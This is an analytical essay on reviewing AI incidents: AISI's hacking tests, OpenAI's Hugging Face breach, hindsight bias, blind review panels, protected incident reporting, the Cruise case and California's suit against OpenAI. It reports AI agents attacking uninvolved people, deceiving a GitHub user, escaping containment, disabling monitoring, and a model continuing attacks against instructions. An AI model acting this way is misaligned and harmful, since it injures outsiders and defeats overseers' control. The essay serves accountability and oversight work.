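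- AISI never told the agents to leave real people and systems alone.

AISI also admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on people being alert, a detail that an organisation concerned only with its reputation would have left out.

### What an outsider could check

The claims in AISI's favour are vaguer. Outsiders can't check whether it has "strong safety practices" without seeing them, and the report contains evidence for and against this. AISI wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. So it knew how to restrict an agent's internet access, but had not done so in its hacking tests, where an agent was most likely to attack somebody.

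AISI also wrote that it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures". The alert did come from its security team, but an outsider recognised the attack before AISI stopped it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described a timeline from AISI's technical report in which a user of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, publicly warned that the agent's contribution contained malware. The agent was still running and disputed the warning. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind, which was sensible but took evidence out of public view.

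The deception was also described as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". AISI does look for dangerous behaviour, but it set up this exercise to compare two cyber ranges and found the deception by accident.

AISI described its settings as common practice. That seems true of switching off a model's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic also calls standard for such tests, but not of allowing open internet access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, compared the summer's incidents for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and only AISI had done so on purpose. Martin thought the lack of monitoring ("You just don't test without monitoring") was the failure the incidents had in common.

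The claim that no real-world harm resulted is easier to check, because GitHub and the people the agents contacted could dispute it. AISI qualified the claim, writing that some actions had a limited real-world effect. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious ran an agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

### Who approved the settings

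AISI wrote that the risk of internet access "was judged to be acceptable" for earlier models, but did not say who made that judgement. The technical report calls the access a "deliberate part" of the testing, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, so someone decided to allow it. AISI could leave out a junior engineer's name, but readers need to know how senior the decision-maker was, what that person considered, and whether anyone asked for the decision to be reopened.

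There were reasons to reopen it in the week before the attack. The dates of OpenAI's disclosure and of AISI's own blog posts line up awkwardly:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. |
| 21 | AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its own evaluations of hacking ability. |
| 23 | AISI published early lessons from stress-testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. |
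| 25 | AISI's agents began acting against real people, with no dedicated monitor watching. |

In AISI's defence, cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, and four days is little time to change a test. But Anthropic halted its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a reviewer should ask whether anybody at AISI proposed the same. Willison, writing on August 5, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the disabled safeguards, although it would have been harder to predict on July 24.

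### The six questions

| Question | AISI's review |
|---|---|
| Who appointed the reviewers? | AISI used its own staff and chose METR to conduct an outside review. |
| Who set the scope? | AISI set its own. In August it was still working out METR's scope with METR. |
| Who controlled the evidence? | AISI did. It later shared transcripts with Anthropic and METR. |
| Who could edit the report? | AISI, which wrote and published it. |
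| What protected witnesses? | AISI mentioned no protection when it announced its findings. |
| Who must answer the recommendations? | AISI promised three changes and later announced that it had made them. |

These answers resemble those for the Federal Reserve's first review of Silicon Valley Bank, except that the Fed also released many of its internal documents.

METR's review could improve some of the answers. By late October AISI was giving METR the transcripts and "relevant access", but apparently no review had been published by early December. The transcripts would let METR check AISI's account of what the agents did, but would not show who had approved the internet access. To find that out, METR would probably need access to AISI's emails, risk assessments and staff, and it is unclear whether the agreed scope includes them.

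AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Ministers therefore answer to Parliament for it, a parliamentary committee could question its managers, and the National Audit Office could examine how it approves risky tests. It is unclear whether any of them has examined the decision. AISI declined an interview with Scientific American, and the government did not make its staff available either.

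### AISI investigates the model

AISI (2026) later described the August report as a "first step". The most detailed follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out on October 23 and examined why the model had acted as it did. Six AISI researchers signed this study of Anthropic's model, whereas the August report, which covered AISI's own decisions, was unsigned.

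Like Anthropic, the researchers reran the model in simulation with changed evidence. During a long run, an agent works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5's most serious action and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

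They then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues are rightly concerned about those three. But the other 22 matter for judging AISI, because such an instruction might have prevented the worst of the incident, and AISI had admitted that its agents received none in July.

This evidence is only suggestive. The instruction came on top of 16 other warnings and shortly before the decision. Anthropic found in its own reruns that a reminder was much less effective after a few more turns, so an instruction at the start of a long task might have lost its effect. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that testers would normally put such a limit in the prompt, where a model may give it more weight than in a summary. AISI could settle this by rerunning the original task in simulation with the missing sentence restored.

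The researchers also gave eight recent models 100 simulated hacking challenges and found that other models would attack uninvolved people too. This is evidence against attributing the incident to bad luck with one model or to the settings alone. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute put more emphasis on the people involved. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, warning that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

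### A small circle of reviewers

AISI, the leading developers and METR test one another's work, and each needs something from the others.

AISI evaluates Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and probes the companies' monitors. It has no power to demand access, so it relies on memoranda with the UK government in which, as AISI describes them, the companies commit to working with it. Anthropic also analysed its model's behaviour in AISI's test. On the day AISI's report came out, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as looking forward to "partnering" with AISI while conducting its own investigation. AISI calls Anthropic's analysis independent, but "separate" would be more accurate, because the two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and they discussed their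 findings as they went.

METR, having investigated OpenAI's incident, is also reviewing AISI's and Anthropic's, and it works by invitation in every case.

There are also more distant overlaps. AISI has published joint research with Irregular, the contractor whose misconfigured tests let Claude reach the internet. Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought it should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. He runs Apollo Research, which has staff working inside OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, was a witness at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent attacks in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

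There is no public evidence that anyone in this circle has softened a finding to keep its access, and some of the findings are harsh. Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its actions more often than any other model they tested. AISI and Anthropic also have partly opposed interests, as an airline and a manufacturer do after a crash. If the model was at fault rather than the test, AISI looks better and the developers look worse. In statements to Scientific American, OpenAI stressed that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" and Anthropic called for stronger standards for test environments.

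But neither company has much reason to ask which AISI manager approved the settings, because its own managers could face the same question after the next incident. Outside critics may also go easy on a public body. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, said that OpenAI "screwed up really badly" but acknowledged being harder on companies than on independent evaluators, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An evaluator that runs agents with safeguards switched off can do as much damage as a developer, so it should meet the same standard.

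AISI also wants to help write that standard. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, without seeking to make them compulsory. AISI's experience in July could improve this advice, but it also gives AISI a stake in how strict the standards are, since readers will compare them with its own conduct.

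Hardly anyone outside AISI, METR and the developers could rerun Mythos 5 without its safeguards and interpret the results, which is a good reason to have METR read the transcripts. But an experienced auditor with AISI's emails and risk assessments could probably find out who approved the internet access without knowing how a language model works. So the shortage of qualified people, the usual excuse for letting this circle review itself, is a poor reason to let AISI review its own decisions.

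### The case for publishing quickly

AISI disclosed the incident within a week so that others could learn from it, which is a strong reason. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the incident and told GitHub before publishing. Anyone else running hacking tests with open internet access could then check their own settings. If AISI had waited for METR's review, the public would probably have heard nothing for at least four months.

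The early report has also held up fairly well, because AISI did not commit to an explanation of the model's behaviour. AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis gave "a mixed picture". Anthropic had been much more confident about Claude's beliefs five days earlier, and had to withdraw its explanation in September.

AISI did not have to assess itself to report the facts about internet access, monitoring and faulty prompts, which other testers could use straight away. They did not need AISI's opinion of its own safety practices, and AISI could have left that judgement to METR.

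## Keeping hindsight out of the findings

Anyone who now judges AISI's decision to give its agents open internet access knows that some of the agents went on to attack real people, which the staff did not know when they made the decision. Psychologists have measured how much this kind of knowledge distorts judgement since the 1970s, and the distortion can be large enough to reverse a reviewer's verdict. Asking people to ignore what they know hardly helps.

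### How an outcome changes the past

For a 1975 paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

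In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an outcome had happened judged it more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was for a British victory, which rose from 34% to 57%. People's beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of one fact, that early defeats had taught the officers caution, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

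Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the ending, but the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Even an official's sincere memory of what seemed likely is therefore weak evidence of what the official expected.

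*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it would. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found an effect of about the same size and called it small. The effect was weaker for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, so it may be somewhat weaker in incident reviews too. It also doesn't appear every time: FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures.

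### The same care, judged by its result

Outcome bias, unlike hindsight bias, can distort a verdict even when everybody knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the result was good.

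Twenty students is a tiny sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each participant saw only one outcome, so they could not match their answer to an earlier one. The bias appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Professionals also let a known outcome affect how they judge a decision. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, with identical care but with a temporary injury made permanent or a permanent one made temporary. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and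 rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

Outcomes also affect what reviewers recommend. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents and what an investigation had found, and varied the harm to the patient. Among 41 experts in patient safety, six chose a punitive recommendation when the patient suffered little or no harm, and ten when the patient died. Those numbers are small, but the general public and hospital staff shifted the same way. Participants also thought it less important to investigate when nobody was badly hurt, which would be a mistake with AI incidents that do little damage only because somebody was alert.

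### The flood in Duluth

The experiment closest to an incident review is Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. Seventy-six Stanford students heard evidence about a fictional drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or loose boats could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator who could raise it would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. Under a standard legal rule, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The city should therefore hire the operator if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

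Of the 25 students who heard the case as a planning decision, six (24%) would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard it as a lawsuit after a flood and were told to consider only what the city had known beforehand. Of these, 29 (57%) found the city liable for not hiring the operator, although three quarters of the first group would have made the same choice.

About half of the 51 also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference. Of those who heard them, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest.

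### What reduces the bias

That failure is typical. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which researchers told people to try harder, rewarded accurate answers or explained the bias, without success. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, training people to judge their own performance better did not significantly reduce the bias either.

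The most promising mental exercise is to argue for an outcome that did not happen. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a study in which physicians who knew the correct diagnosis had to give a reason each rival diagnosis might have been right. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. The Duluth jurors only had to imagine alternatives, and writing them down may be what helps. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable.

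AI models that draft reviews may need a similar correction. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examined AI agents that write lessons for their own later runs. When a sound choice failed by chance, the agent's lesson could steer its next run towards a worse tool. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing lessons made this less common.

Withholding the outcome from reviewers is more reliable than any of these exercises, because they can't be biased by an outcome they don't know. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, recommends this for classifying diagnostic mistakes. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a similar method in medical teaching, where experts reason through a case in front of students without knowing how it ended.

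### Rebuilding the decision

Before a panel can judge a decision blind, somebody has to work out what each decision-maker knew, and when. The staff who handled the June 27 alert knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not, so it would be too crude to write that "OpenAI knew." A reviewer should collect everything each person had received by the date of the decision, including anything that now looks irrelevant, because knowing the outcome changes what looks relevant. It also helps to finish this timeline before writing the story. Roese and Vohs report that the better a story explains an event, the more inevitable the event seems.

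The file should include the warnings that came to nothing. Fischhoff's later collection, *Judgment and Decision Making*, credits a study of Pearl Harbor by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, which showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. To judge the response to OpenAI's June 27 alert, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had seen that month. Letting the run continue was an understandable mistake if there were 200 and the rest were harmless, but much harder to excuse if there were three.

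The review file should also include similar decisions that ended well. Baron and Hershey remark that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that worked. Suppose ten teams approved open internet access on the same evidence and only one had an incident. That team was probably unlucky rather than unusually careless, but all ten may have been wrong, as NASA was when it treated each safe landing as proof that loose foam did not matter. By comparing the cases, a reviewer can tell whether to criticise one team or a common practice.

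A review can still use hindsight to decide what to change. According to Roese and Vohs, knowing the outcome is useful for future plans but misleading for judging past decisions. A report can separate the two by putting its remedies in one chapter and its verdicts on people in another. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot biased wording in news, lists signs of hindsight that an editor could look for in the verdicts, such as "they should have known" or early warnings quoted without the doubts people had at the time.

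### An invented example

Suppose a reviewer recruits 40 people who approve risky computer tests at other organisations and splits them at random into two panels of 20. Both panels read the same file on a decision to give an AI agent open internet access, with everything the approvers had received by the day they agreed. One panel also reads that the agent later attacked an outside company. The reviewer mixes the file with five others about approvals that caused no trouble, so that it does not stand out.

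| | Blind panel | Informed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Called the approval unreasonable | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Median estimate of the chance of an attack on outsiders | 4% | 12% |
| Would have insisted on live monitoring | 17 of 20 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The gap in the first row is 35 percentage points. Reviewers were assigned to panels at random and only the ending differed, so the gap estimates how much knowing the outcome changed the verdict. If all the reviewers had known the outcome, a clear majority would have condemned the approval, and about half of that criticism would have come from hindsight and outcome bias. The criticism about monitoring, by contrast, hardly depends on the outcome, so the review can include it with confidence.

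The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 64 points, so the bias could be slight or very large. With five people on each panel, the result would be nearly useless. Suppose two of the five blind members and four of the five informed ones objected, a gap of 40 points. Even if knowing the outcome made no difference and the six critics were assigned to panels at random, at least four would land on the informed panel 26% of the time. A reviewer would need roughly 40 people on each panel to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 30 points, about the size that Caplan and colleagues found. A small panel's reasons can still be useful. If two people who know nothing of the attack both ask why nobody was watching the agent, the question is a fair one.

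The blind majority may also be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may suffer from a "foresight bias", in which events that have not happened yet seem unlikely to happen at all. A blind panel could therefore share the complacency of the people it is judging, which is a good reason to ask it for probabilities as well as verdicts. Suppose that limiting the agent to a list of approved websites would have cost $20,000 in staff time, and that an attack would cost $1 million. Under the rule in the Duluth case, the limit was worth having if the chance of an attack was above 2%. The blind panel's median estimate was 4%, which counts against the approval, even though 14 of the panel's 20 members called it reasonable.

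### "No one could have known"

An overseer reviewing itself has a strong incentive to overcorrect for hindsight. Roese and Vohs describe how, after bad news, bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, while people who were in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which absolves them. Both may be sincere, but an outside critic will probably exaggerate how foreseeable an incident was, and the overseer will probably understate it.

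A blind panel corrects only the critic's error, and an overseer that controls the file can exploit the panel. If the overseer leaves out one awkward email, the panel will acquit in good faith, and the acquittal will look more rigorous than an ordinary excuse. Someone other than the overseer should therefore assemble the file, or at least check it against the original records.

Dated records are the best way to tell a fair plea of ignorance from a convenient one:

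| What the records from before the incident show | What follows |
|---|---|
| A specific warning reached someone who could act, and that person gave no reason for rejecting it | The criticism stands without any help from hindsight. |
| The person rejected the warning and wrote down why | Judge the reason by what was known that day. |
| Staff saw the danger, but the warning never reached anyone who could act | Look at how the organisation passes on bad news. |
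| The warning was one of many, and nearly all the others were false alarms | Missing it may have been reasonable. Ask why the alarms were so poor. |
| Nobody gave a warning, but somebody had a duty to look for the danger | The failure was in not looking. |
| Nobody gave a warning, and nobody had a duty to look | "No one could have known" is probably true. |

The FAA's conduct before the Washington collision fits two of these rows. The controllers did not remember being given a reason when their proposal was rejected, and the agency had no record of its yearly chart reviews. A reviewer could make both criticisms without knowing about the crash. Reviewers need to apply the same test to AISI's unrevised judgement of the risk.

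A written warning does not by itself show that a decision was unreasonable when it was made. The Duluth file contained a memo recommending that the city consider a winter operator, yet most of the students who did not know about the flood decided against one. Reviewers have to ask how specific a warning was, how much money or effort acting on it would have taken, and what the recipient did next.

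An overseer should not benefit when there are no records. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is fairer evidence of a bad decision when the decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not looking systematically at what outcomes can reveal about earlier risks and decisions. The easiest remedy is for the approver to record, before a risky test, the estimated chance of serious trouble, the reasons for that estimate, and what new information would reopen the decision. This takes a few minutes, and reviewers then don't have to rely on a memory distorted by the outcome.

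### Incidents everyone has heard of

An obvious objection to blind panels for AI is that almost anyone qualified to judge the Hugging Face incident has read about it and would recognize it at once from a file about hacking agents and a message board. Kamin and Rachlinski saw the same difficulty in court, where jurors can hardly avoid knowing that an accident happened.

Disguising an incident can partly keep hindsight out of a review. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, took a real psychiatric case from a published homicide investigation and gave it to groups of doctors with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. A reviewer could do the same with a single decision from a famous incident. Few people would recognise an on-call engineer's choice about one alert if the reviewer changed the names, the company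 and the type of test. The incident's best-known decision would be much harder to disguise, and changing too many details would alter the risk that the panel has to judge.

Reviewing quickly also helps. AISI took a week to publish its report, so a small panel under a confidentiality agreement could in principle have judged the internet access before the news came out. But the file would have been incomplete, and the staff who would have had to assemble it were busy containing the damage.

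An AI model could also serve as a blind reader if its training data ended before the incident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that telling a model to disregard a person's race and gender, or to answer as if it did not know them, moved its answers further from those of a copy that had never seen the information. Letting the model consult such a copy worked much better. The tests covered two models and dealt with race, gender and users' opinions, not incidents, so using a model as a blind reader in incident reviews is only a promising idea. Twenty copies of one model would also share the same blind spots, so they would not count as 20 independent readers.

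The best way to keep hindsight out is to collect judgements before anything goes wrong. Every month, an overseer could send a random sample of its risky approvals to outside reviewers and file their judgements. If one of those approvals later led to an incident, the review would already have an assessment made without knowledge of the outcome. Most of the judgements would never be needed, and the sample might miss the approval that led to an incident. But the reviewers might also object to an approval in time for somebody to change it.

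## Getting truthful evidence from developers

A blind panel can judge a decision fairly only if its file is complete, and the developer usually holds the records. Its employees may leave things out because they are embarrassed, because a manager wants them to, or because they could lose their jobs. Governments have four main ways of getting the truth from them:

| Tool | How it works | How it fails |
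|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | An investigator can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce the demand. | Lawyers hand over as little as they can, and nobody can hand over a record that doesn't exist. |
| Protection from use | Nobody can use what a witness says in a lawsuit or disciplinary case. | It may shield someone who deserves punishment. |
| Confidentiality | The investigator keeps the witness's name or statement secret. | Outsiders can't check the findings against the evidence. |
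| Penalties for concealment | A lie or a serious omission costs more than the truth would have. | Someone has to discover the concealment. |

Compulsion and penalties make silence expensive, while protection and confidentiality make honesty cheaper. Most schemes that work combine the two approaches.

### Pilots who report themselves

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

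The FAA set up a scheme in 1975 for people to report such mistakes. Pilots were wary of it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone the person for details. They then remove everything that identifies the person and send back the part of the form with the name on it. Reports are confidential until this step and anonymous only afterward, though people often call the whole system anonymous.

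In return, the FAA waives any fine or licence suspension for the mistake, on four conditions:

- The person broke the rule by accident.
- The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that the person was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days.

The FAA gives up only the penalty and promises not to use the report itself as evidence. It can still investigate using radar data or a complaint from another pilot, and can still record a violation. Because the scheme excludes accidents, it mostly collects near misses, which investigators would otherwise rarely hear about.

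### A protected space in English hospitals

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, an independent statutory body since October 2023, investigates risks to patients across the health service and private care. It protects the evidence it gathers, and its investigators can also enter premises, demand documents and require staff to answer questions. Anyone who obstructs them or knowingly gives them false information commits a crime.

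The Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids the body to disclose the evidence it gathers, except as its investigations and reports require. The body may also disclose evidence to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients. Others who want the evidence, including a coroner examining a death, have to ask the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the risk that future witnesses will keep quiet. The body's reports do not assign blame, and courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators generally cannot use them to decide whether someone was at fault.

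The protection does not cover evidence that exists elsewhere, so a patient can still get medical records from the hospital and sue over what they contain.

A government-commissioned review in 2025 recommended moving the investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes. Even as a separate branch, they would belong to an organisation whose inspections they might need to criticise. Congress took the NTSB out of the transport department in 1974 to avoid a similar conflict.

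### Do people report more?

Danish air traffic control provides striking evidence that legal protection encourages people to report. Before 2001, controllers could face prosecution over what they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law that year made reporting compulsory but confidential, and protected people who reported from punishment except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

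Most of these events must have gone unreported before, because controllers had not started making 60 times as many mistakes. But Denmark changed several things at once, including the duty to report and the kinds of events it covered, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the immunity.

NASA has received roughly two million aviation safety reports since 1976, but this total is hard to interpret. Many pilots file a report whenever they might have broken a rule, to protect themselves from penalties. England's health service has collected around two million incident reports a year through its ordinary reporting system, which offers staff no comparable immunity. Protection probably matters most for reports that could end someone's career. Showing that extra reports prevent accidents is also much harder than counting them.

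AI developers need reports from people as well as from automated monitors, because an engineer who notices something odd may be the only source of evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

But the aviation bargain does not fit companies as well. NASA's scheme protects individuals, who gain little from breaking the rules and may die if they make a mistake. An AI company may earn a lot of money by testing a model before the safeguards are ready. If it could cancel the penalty by filing a report, it might treat reporting as permission to break the rules. It makes more sense to give generous protection to the engineer who describes the decision and much less to the company that made it.

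### What victims and courts object to

If a surgeon admits to a protected investigator that an operation went wrong because the surgeon skipped a check, the patient's family may never learn this, although they have the best claim to know. Patients' groups raised this objection while Parliament was considering the English scheme. Courts also worry that a judge or coroner who cannot see relevant evidence may reach the wrong conclusion.

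The usual way to get truthful evidence is to protect what people tell investigators, but not the underlying facts, and to exclude reckless conduct from that protection. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, police asked the High Court for evidence held by Britain's air accident investigators. The court released cockpit film, which existed whether or not the pilot cooperated, but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators.

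Under this rule, OpenAI's alert of June 27, the agents' transcripts and the decision to let the run continue would all remain open to everyone with a legal right to them. The rule would protect only what the on-call employee later told an investigator to explain that decision. A court could still judge the decision from the records.

One of the rule's two gaps is that some facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer warned a manager in a corridor, the protected interview may be the only evidence of the warning. The investigator can at least publish that somebody gave a warning, without naming the source, so that others know to look for it.

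The exclusion for recklessness also weakens the promise. An engineer who ignored an alert cannot know whether someone will later call that a mistake or recklessness, so a cautious lawyer will advise silence. It would help to write clear examples of each before any incident, and to have someone other than the employer decide, because the employer may want an employee to blame.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

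On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met several regulators the next day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise had video of the whole event, and more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The motor vehicles department later said Cruise had shown it only the video up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video.

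Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Its January 2024 report found that employees had played or tried to play the full video, but that bad internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's employees had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, and none of them mentioned it. Cruise also left the dragging out of what it told journalists, and did not correct that account after learning it was incomplete.

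The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them.

The penalties came from four agencies:

| Date | Agency | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
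| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million, for crash reports that left out the dragging |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine |

In the agreement with the Justice Department that postponed its prosecution, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with what its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had concluded ten months earlier. The firm had harshly criticized Cruise's culture, which was embarrassing but not illegal, and was much more cautious about intent, which could bring criminal charges. Its evidence may have been inconclusive, but a company's own lawyers are badly placed to judge that.

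Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped operating its driverless taxis, its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Cruise's conduct in the meetings was hard to punish because people remembered the meetings differently and a bad connection was a plausible excuse. The omission in its written crash reports was easier to punish, because federal rules required Cruise to file them and anyone could see that they did not mention the dragging. An AI regulator could similarly require a senior employee to sign a short statement of the most serious facts the company knows. Handing over a video or a million pages of transcripts should not count as disclosing what they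 contain.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta sued the company on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua reported that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information",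 blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. A company spokesperson said the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson called the company's response to the Hugging Face incident "extensive and transparent" and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

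No court has tested the allegations. The gap between 80 and 27 might partly reflect different definitions of losing control, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which is little time for a large search of company records. Still, the state had learned how many incidents there were, which was not in the voluntary reports on the Hugging Face attack. It did not get the details, so even a subpoena may only begin a dispute over what the company must hand over.

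Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, which would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The court could count differently, but the order to change practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, called the request for that order "somewhat underspecified" and compared the suit with those of other states, which mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users. California's suit treats the public and the owners of the hacked systems as the victims.

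### Does suing discourage the next disclosure?

Some evidence suggests that it would. Alabama's attorney general also demanded documents from OpenAI in *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026), which defines the incident partly by citing the accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring.

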